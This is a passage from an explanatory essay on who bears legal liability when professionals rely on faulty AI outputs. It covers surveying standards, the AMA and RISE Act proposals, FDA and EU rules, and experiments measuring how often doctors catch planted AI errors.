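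That seems optimistic. Berz notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2012 that *Fairchild* is a narrow exception, and argues that a broad change to the rules on causation would probably need legislation. Defendants would also have reason to complain, because if patients had to prove only an increased risk whenever an AI error was unexplained, a hospital could have to pay for injuries it probably did not cause.

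Jeffery's concern is therefore strongest when the program or its records no longer exist. Better experiments cannot help in those cases, and the *Keefe* approach depends on a duty to keep records. Professional bodies can create evidence of such a duty without waiting for Parliament or a test case.

### The surveyors' standard

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) regulates surveyors, who value and inspect property. Its AI standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), came into force on 9 March 2026 and applies to members worldwide. It sets mandatory rules for AI outputs that materially affect a surveyor's service, such as a document summary used in a report. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, was in the standard's working group.

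| Stage | What surveyors and their firms must do |
|---|---|
| Before buying or using a system | Record why AI is the most appropriate tool, ask the supplier in writing about training data and liability, and record how far anyone has tested the system |
| While using it | Keep a register of systems and review dates, and update a register of risks at least every three months |
| When relying on an output | Write down the assumptions, any concerns about reliability and whether the output is fit for its purpose, with a named surveyor accepting responsibility |
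| When producing many outputs | Check random samples at regular intervals |
| When dealing with clients | Tell them in writing beforehand when and why the firm will use AI, and set out how they can challenge its use, seek redress or opt out, if they can |

If a supplier will not answer the questions, the firm can still buy the system but must record the missing information as a risk. A surveyor who decides that an output is unfit for its purpose must tell the client in writing.

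RICS expects judges to take its standards into account. In a negligence claim, a client's expert could use the standard as evidence of what competent surveyors do. A firm that had ignored a mandatory rule would struggle to find a responsible body of peers to support it. A missing record could also matter under *Keefe*. The Taskforce gives the example of a professional who should have recorded a decision about an output's reliability, which closely matches what RICS now requires.

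The RICS rule on sampling is less strict than the duty in *Noland*, which requires lawyers to read every case they cite. It suits a firm that produces thousands of automated valuations, but RICS does not set a sample size. If 2 per cent of valuations are seriously wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 45 per cent chance of including one, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. Whoever checks the sample must also be able to recognise the error, perhaps by visiting the property or comparing recent sales.

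The quality of a surveyor's records does not determine whether a valuation is correct or negligent. English courts usually ask whether the figure fell outside the range that competent valuers could have reached, often 5 to 15 per cent either side of the right value. If a house is worth £400,000 and the acceptable margin is 5 per cent, a surveyor who copied £390,000 from an AI program without any record could face discipline from RICS, but would probably owe the client nothing. At £300,000, the surveyor would have to justify the figure, and a written decision from the time would be the best evidence that someone had considered whether to trust the program.

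## Laws and proposals that shift liability to developers and hospitals

When a careful doctor follows a program's faulty recommendation and could not have known it was wrong, the injured patient bears the loss unless the hospital or developer pays.

Deepika Srivastava, an executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, says in Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) that current American malpractice law provides "no clear allocation of liability" among doctors, health systems and technology companies. She thinks doctors carry most of the risk because they sign the record and make the decision. But when the law professor Sara Gerke ran six focus groups in the United States and Europe, surgeons were very sceptical about holding manufacturers liable without a clear defect, though some wanted to share responsibility when a surgeon had followed the output properly.

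### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told Law360 that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. Lawyers call that party the "cheapest cost avoider", and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar argument in 1970.

Suppose a hospital requires its emergency doctors to see patients in the order that a triage program sets. An ambulance crew brings in a man who is dizzy and vomiting, and records that his speech was slurred when they found him. A faulty connection keeps that record from reaching the program, which ranks him as low risk. The doctor's screen shows the ranking but not the information behind it. By the time the doctor examines him, it is too late to give the drug that could have dissolved the clot in his brain, and he is left disabled.

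Suppose also that this fault injures two patients a year at the hospital, at a cost of $500,000 each, and that the program ranks 20,000 patients a year as low risk. The three parties could take these precautions:

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented at this hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Promptly question every low-risk patient again, at $60 each | $1.2 million | $500,000, if this catches half the errors |
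| Hospital | Regularly compare ambulance records with what reached the program | $50,000 | $800,000 |
| Developer | Make the program refuse to rank patients whose records are incomplete | $100,000 for all its customers | $950,000 |

Under the Hand formula, the doctor was not negligent, because the burden of questioning everyone again outweighs the harm it would prevent. The hospital and the developer could each have taken a worthwhile precaution. Making the doctor pay anyway would encourage needless questions and brain scans without fixing the connection.

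The answer changes if the man's face was drooping when the doctor walked past him. Noticing that takes seconds, and neither the hospital's data check nor the developer's fix can replace it. A good liability rule would therefore make the doctor responsible for noticing signs at the bedside and someone else responsible for the lost record.

### The American Medical Association's policy

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when they use AI as intended and it injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the policy would make hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors that result from requiring a particular product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data.

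The policy followed an AMA issue brief that divided responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to keep AI from harming patients when so much of its development and use is outside their control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can make customers reimburse vendors for claims that patients bring.

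The AMA has held part of this position for years. *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, in Nashville Medical News, quotes an earlier policy under which anyone who mandates an AI tool "must be assigned all applicable liability". The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, took nearly the opposite view. Ehrenfeld complained that its principles would make the doctor solely liable. Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the analysis of the four situations a doctor may face, told Law360 that the federation's emphasis on doctors surprised him. He thought hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly, and also pointed to developers.

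The argument is strongest for tools that doctors have to use. A doctor who distrusts an optional program can ignore it, but the doctor in the triage example could not choose another queue. The hospital chose the program and controlled the connection that failed, so making it pay gives it a reason to test both.

The phrase "as intended" is harder to apply. Developers usually tell clinicians to use decision support alongside their own judgement, and HLC advise companies to make this clear in marketing and training because it could reduce their risk in court. A developer could then argue that any doctor who accepted a wrong answer was not using the tool as intended. If courts agreed, the protection would cover almost no doctors who needed it. If courts read the phrase broadly, it could protect a doctor who never examined the patient.

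The AMA also wants doctors to oversee AI, and says its delegates adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should remain an assistive tool. That position is hard to reconcile with protecting doctors from liability unless the protection covers only errors that a careful doctor could not have found. Negligence law should already clear a careful doctor who missed such an error, but a statute could spare the doctor years of litigation.

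Hospitals could also avoid liability for required tools by calling them optional. A hospital might "recommend" its triage program and then question every doctor who departs from the ranking. Lawmakers would need to look at how the hospital treats doctors who don't follow the program, as the plaintiffs in *Lokken* did when they pointed to staff targets.

The insurance requirement would help patients with valid claims against defendants who could not otherwise pay. It could also improve safety, because an insurer has reason to ask for test results before setting a price. These proposals are an association's policy and would not bind courts unless legislators enacted them.

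### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors their products make when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. The professional would remain liable under ordinary law.

To qualify for the protection, a developer would have to publish the system's design specification and a model card, which describes how the system was trained and tested. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limits, failure modes and suitable uses. It would lose the protection if it did not update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure mode. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

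Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again, and Lummis is leaving the Senate that month.

The bill goes further than the learned intermediary doctrine because it would also block claims that the developer should have designed the product better.

This division of responsibility is sensible when the professional is a lawyer. Once a developer has disclosed that its chatbot invents cases, the lawyer is the cheapest cost avoider because lawyers can look up the citations, at least until developers can eliminate invented ones.

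The disclosure helps the stroke patient much less. If the developer's documentation warns that rankings may be unreliable when records are missing, the doctor knows that some rankings are wrong but still can't tell which. The developer could keep its protection by writing that warning instead of spending $100,000 on the fix. A hospital that read the warning might buy a different program, but one with a long contract may have little choice.

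Better disclosure would be useful even without immunity. Gerke told Physicians Practice that the lack of labelling standards for AI devices keeps users from learning basic facts such as which data the developers used. The AMA and Lummis both want developers to disclose more, but the AMA's policy makes disclosure a duty, while the RISE Act rewards it with immunity. If a legislature adopted both protections, neither the doctor nor the developer would have to pay the stroke patient, who could sue only the hospital.

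### The FDA's line for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must support health professionals' decisions using medical information, and it must not analyse images or signals such as an EKG. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

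The last condition is close to a legal definition of a transparent tool. A program that recommends a drug can qualify if it shows the guideline and the patient facts behind the recommendation, but one that shows only "low risk" should not.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the exclusion narrowly and generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency relaxed this position in revised guidance in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. It kept the requirement for independent review, and it still considers that software for time-critical decisions fails this requirement, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation.

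The change is reasonable because adding a bad option to a list does not help a doctor check the good one. But a single answer may discourage doctors from considering alternatives, and the test depends on what the software is meant to let them review, not whether they review it.

The triage program would probably count as a device because the decision is urgent and the doctor cannot see what the program used. Its developer would normally need FDA clearance before selling it. The law professor David Simon told Physicians Practice that the common route for devices, 510(k), does not usually require clinical data, and he expects many claims against manufacturers that use this route. Patients can generally still sue under state law over a device cleared this way, whereas the FDA's stricter premarket approval blocks many such claims.

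Much clinical AI falls outside the FDA's control. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) warns that no national policy governs AI that is not a medical device. The FDA's classification also does not determine who pays damages. A developer that avoids regulation by promising that doctors can review its software's recommendations may cite the same promise in court to blame a doctor who did not review them. A judge should ask whether the software showed the doctor enough information to find the error.

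### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union has gone furthest in moving liability to developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. National laws must apply the new rules to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers standalone software.

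A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how foreseeably connected products may affect it. That should help the stroke patient, because hospital records often go missing in transfer, and a safe triage program should detect when they do. A missed stroke alone does not prove a defect, since even a good program will sometimes be wrong.

The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove claims about opaque systems. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or its causal role if the patient shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The hospital's fault does not reduce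 what the manufacturer owes the patient, but the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A client who loses a lawsuit because a chatbot invented a case therefore cannot sue the developer under the directive.

It also does not make a hospital liable for using a tool carelessly. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such fault-based claims. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so. Patients suing hospitals still depend on national law.

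### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets safety duties for high-risk systems, including those used for emergency patient triage. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their outputs, watch for automation bias and override them. Organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also ensure that the data they control suits its purpose, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

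These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Some triage programs could fall into both groups.

The Act should make it easier for injured patients to obtain compensation, although it does not give them a right to it. Under the product directive, a court must presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A patient injured in early 2027 could use the new liability rules but usually could not use the oversight duties as evidence.

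### Who would pay the stroke patient

In the triage example, the choice of scheme matters more to the hospital and the developer than to the doctor, who probably did nothing careless.

| Scheme | Who would probably pay | Who would have reason to fix the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Current American law | The hospital or developer, if the patient proves carelessness or, against the developer, a defect that the state's law recognises; otherwise nobody | The hospital; the developer's incentive depends on the state and the contract |
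| AMA policy | The hospital that required the program, and possibly the vendor | Both |
| RISE Act | The hospital, if it was careless; otherwise nobody, as long as the developer had disclosed the problem | The hospital; the developer would have reason to document the fault |
| EU law from 9 December 2026 | The developer, if the program was defective, and the hospital too if national law finds it at fault | The developer above all, and the hospital if it may have to contribute |

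In England, the patient may also be able to rely on the hospital's non-delegable duty and leave the hospital to pursue the developer. In the United States, a licence like the one in *Sampson* could help the developer by assigning clinical decisions to the hospital. It should help less here, because the complaint is about how the program handled missing data.

If the man had arrived with a drooping face that the doctor ignored, the doctor could be liable under current American law, the RISE Act and most European national laws. Under the AMA's policy, the doctor's liability would depend on whether ignoring that symptom counted as using the tool as intended.

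### Objections from vendors and hospitals

Developers can fairly say that they did not build the hospital's ambulance connection and can't see it. Rules that make them pay for every error could also keep useful products off the market. Suppose the triage program prevents ten disabling strokes a year at the hospital but causes two, a net reduction of eight. If the developer must pay $1 million for the two it causes and earns only $300,000 a year from the hospital, it will raise its price or stop selling to the hospital.

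This objection is convincing for errors that nobody knows how to prevent, but weak for the missing record, because the developer could avoid most of the $1 million by spending $100,000. The EU's defect requirement helps separate these cases, although courts will sometimes find it hard to tell an unavoidable miss from bad design.

HLC point out that developers may struggle to warn doctors about uncertainty and known failures without overstating the risk or making the tool less useful. Doctors will soon learn to ignore warnings that appear with every ranking, whereas a warning that appears only when a record is missing would show them whom to examine first.

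The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk, Bettelheim reports. That objection is fair for a program that sorts appointment letters, but a triage program can fail after approval because a hospital changes its records system, so monitoring it after sale is well worth the burden.

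Hospitals generally want developers to do that monitoring, because many systems are black boxes whose flaws are hard to identify. A small hospital may have nobody who could test a model. But the hospital in the example could have found the fault just by comparing two sets of records, because the fault was outside the model. Srivastava told Physicians Practice that health systems are "not off the hook" for technology that their doctors use, and that they must vet it, train staff and set up safeguards.

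Hospitals and developers will try to divide the cost of liability by contract, whatever the law provides. Simon advises medical practices to ask a manufacturer how it validated its system and whether it will pay for the doctor's defence if something goes wrong. A developer may refuse to pay because it is small, but a hospital that still requires doctors to use the tool should be ready to pay for their defence itself.

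## Whether human review catches AI errors

Most of these rules assume that a professional who reviews an AI output has a fair chance of noticing errors. Researchers can test that assumption by showing doctors wrong advice and recording how many accept it. Doctors usually reject some of the wrong advice but accept much of it, even in experiments where AI help improves their average results.

### Doctors who saw wrong advice

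The newest experiment is reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, some of which were randomly selected to show the doctor an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses. Seeing the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent if not. With so few doctors, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

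Doctors who never saw the AI's wrong suggestion still made the same mistake in nearly two cases in five, presumably because some cases lead people and software to the same error. A doctor who agrees with a wrong answer therefore may not have copied it. This overlap also means that doctors will catch fewer of the software's errors than they would if the two made mistakes independently.

In two randomised trials, researchers planted the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The researchers derived the ratings and colours from three language models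 of different families. The group that saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice, though the true gain could be from about 1 to 14 points.

The lawyer in *Noland* also used several AI systems to check ChatGPT's work, but he still filed 21 fake quotations. He relied on those systems instead of looking up the quotations, whereas the doctors could reconsider when a rating was low. Other models may also spot a planted error more easily than one they would all make themselves.

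The earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which were unaltered for one group and contained errors in three cases for the other. About 70 per cent of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because the trial had no untrained group, it could not show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors, but the course did not eliminate it.

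### Experience helps, but only partly

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
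|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions, so these figures measure how people respond to a believable false answer, not how any real product performs. They still raise doubts about a legal standard that treats an experienced doctor's signature as a safeguard.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, an expert who had correctly placed the sample above or below a 25 per cent threshold switched to the wrong side to agree with the AI. In 29 assessments, an expert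 switched from the wrong side to the correct one. Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less.

That 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it does not mean the experts caught 93 per cent of its errors. Results also vary with the people and the task. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper also discusses an earlier study in which 223 dermatologists relied on AI very little.

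### Explanations that doctors could not use

Regulators have hoped that clinicians would recognise bad advice if the software showed the basis for it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states, who had to identify the cause of patients' respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. A normal AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if it came with an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with an explanation, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

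University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of a chest X-ray the model had used most. The biased model's heatmap highlighted bones, whose density indicates age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. The heatmap accurately showed the fault, but a clinician had to work out why a pneumonia model would rely on bones.

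Citations look more promising, because a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a program that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors answered 16 questions each, then saw the program's answer and sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

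This study used mistakes the program actually made. In 48 cases, the doctor started with the right answer and the program was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the program, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Because the doctors judged which citations were supportive, harder questions may have led to both the convincing sources and the changes of mind.

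Even so, the result raises doubts about the FDA's independent-review test for decision support. These doctors reviewed the basis for the program's answers, and sometimes gave up a correct answer because of it. Lawyers face the same danger when a chatbot cites a real case for a proposition the case does not support.

Other kinds of explanation may work better. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists were most accurate when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step, with its mistakes left uncorrected. But Chanda's results show that average accuracy can rise even when professionals put more trust in wrong answers.

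### What a human signature is worth

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors corrects 15 and signs off on the other 35. The review reduces the error rate from 5 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

Reviewers also sometimes change answers that were right. If *c* is the share of AI errors they catch and *w* is the share of right answers they spoil, the number of errors after review is

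50 × (1 − *c*) + 950 × *w*

The table uses assumed catch rates for three kinds of review.

| Review | Share of AI errors caught | Errors left if the reviewer spoils no right answers | Errors left if the reviewer spoils 2% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| A quick look at the AI's answer | 30% | 35 | 54 |
| The same, with more time | 50% | 25 | 44 |
| A full reading before seeing the AI's answer | 60% | 20 | 39 |

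In the last column, the quick look is worse than no review. This risk grows as the software improves. If the AI got only 10 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of errors would correct three, but wrongly changing four of the 990 right answers would leave more errors than before the review.

Giving reviewers more time might make their errors smaller without preventing many more of them. Rosbach's team gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images, and they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one equally often with and without it. With the countdown, however, they relied more on the AI, and their wrong answers were further from the truth. These results may not hold for reviews that take only a second or two, which is how long patients allege Cigna's doctors spent.

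Some errors are also hard to see because they consist of something left out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on real requests from doctors for specialist advice. More than 80 per cent of the potentially severe errors were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. A reviewer who checks an AI treatment plan line by line could find every line correct and still approve a dangerous plan.

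Low catch rates also make causation harder to prove. Even if a doctor signed off without opening the file, the patient's claim fails if careful reviewers catch only 30 per cent of similar errors, but it could succeed if they catch 60 per cent. The patient's best answer to a low catch rate is that this particular error was easier to spot than most. That is clearly true when the AI misses a drooping face or, in a claim against a lawyer, when it cites a case that is not in the law reports.

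### Reading the case before seeing the answer

Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. It is less clear that reading the scan first improves decisions.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 members of the public to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged before seeing its assessment were correct, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first. Once the people who judged first had seen the AI's assessment and could change their answers, the share who were correct fell to 43.2 per cent, not significantly higher than the other group's 34.2 per cent at the same step.

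An independent reading is therefore of little use if the reader can change it without leaving a record. A hospital could record the first reading and send any conflict with the AI to a second doctor. That would take time, and in many of the conflicts the human would be wrong. When the AI was right, Agudo's participants did much worse if they judged before seeing its answer.

The order made less difference when doctors worked with an AI that gave its normal answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that 70 American doctors scored 85 per cent when a customised GPT-4 answered first and 82 per cent when the doctors answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's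 answers, the trial provides little evidence of how well either order protects patients from bad advice.

An AI that has read a doctor's opinion can't give a truly independent second one. In the study, when the doctors entered their three initial diagnoses first, all three appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48 per cent of the cases sampled, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first.

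### Lawyers, tutors and prison officials

The sanctions rulings can't be used to calculate how often lawyers catch AI errors, because they omit lawyers who found fake citations before filing. Looking up a citation also gives a definite answer, unlike the tasks in the medical experiments, so the low catch rates in those experiments shouldn't excuse a lawyer who didn't look. Those rates are more relevant to a lawyer who reads an AI summary of a thousand contracts and has to sense that something is wrong.

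Professionals in other fields also struggle to catch AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw only the label answered 66 per cent of the questions wrongly, compared with 75.5 per cent for members of the public. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions.

Agudo and colleagues also cite figures from Catalonia, where officials use a program called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials disagree with the program only 3.2 per cent of the time, yet fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2 per cent covers all its ratings, however, and the officials may have been right to accept most of the low-risk ones. They normally did not see the program's accuracy figures, so they had little reason to question a high rating.

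### The critics: Elish and Green

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve had stuck open but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed.

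Her description fits the 35 errors in the worked example well. Each file carries the name of the doctor who approved it, but not the name of anyone who chose the software or decided how many files the doctor had to review. Her description fits Steven Schwartz poorly, because he could have looked up the cases he cited and had good reason to suspect they were fake. The person closest to the error sometimes deserves the blame, and a court can tell by asking what that person could have found out in the time available.

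In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The policies also make flawed tools seem acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who checks the output. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm.

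A hospital can use a doctor's signature in the same way, so his argument applies well beyond government. But if a program is already better than the doctors it would assist, patients lose out while the hospital gathers evidence about oversight. The argument also doesn't imply that reviewers should be removed, since even the weak reviewer in the example corrected 15 errors.

### When review improves results

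Most of these trials compare doctors who have AI help with doctors who don't, and those with help usually do better. That comparison doesn't show whether a doctor's review improves on the AI's own answer, and the results on that question are less favorable. In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. Wu's 101 doctors did better with AI than without, but they often left out its valuable suggestions and scored below many AI systems working alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

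Wu and colleagues also calculated that if the doctors had adopted the good suggestions they ignored, the combined plans would have been better than either the doctors' or the AI's, because the doctors knew things the AI missed. Review is therefore most likely to help when the reviewer has information the program lacked, such as from seeing the patient, or can check its answer against an authoritative source. Knowing where the program tends to fail also helps, as the traffic lights in Qazi's trial suggest.

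Human reviewers sometimes overrule AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a colleague. Pairing a reader with AI was still less accurate overall than pairing two human readers, because the AI raised more false alarms.

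A hospital can measure its catch rate by planting errors in the AI recommendations that staff review, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into security X-rays. If it plants 40 errors and reviewers catch 12, the catch rate is 30 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 18 to 45. The hospital has to remove any errors they miss before those reach a patient. Because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 40, the hospital should also count how many correct recommendations the reviewers change.

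### SCHUFA and the Uber drivers

Two European courts have considered when a decision counts as solely automated even though a human took part in it. Both applied Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. With some exceptions, the article gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects.

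A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score but would not reveal how it weighted her data. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

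The judges worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court did not examine how carefully the lender's staff had read her application.

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding.

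### What a negligence court could borrow

A judge in a malpractice case could ask, as the court did in SCHUFA, how strongly people relied on the output in practice. Suppose the emergency doctors in the triage example changed the program's ranking for one patient in 5,000. A licence that left the final decision to the doctors would then be a poor description of how patients were ranked, and the judge would have good reason to examine how the hospital and the developer had tested the program. A very accurate program needs few corrections, however, so a low rate of changes doesn't prove carelessness. The share of wrong rankings that the doctors changed would be a more useful measure.

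The court in the Uber case usefully asked what the reviewers were qualified to judge and whether they had heard from the affected driver. For a doctor, the equivalent of hearing from the driver is examining the patient. The court also expected Uber to provide the answers, since it had the records. An injured patient normally has to prove the case, but an English judge could follow *Keefe* and take a similar approach to a hospital that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep.

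Neither ruling would help a patient prove causation, which requires showing that a genuine review would have changed the result. The drivers did not have to show this because Article 22 concerns how someone reached a decision. If the hospital's own tests show that even careful reviewers usually miss such errors, the patient may have a better claim against the hospital for relying on review as its only safeguard.
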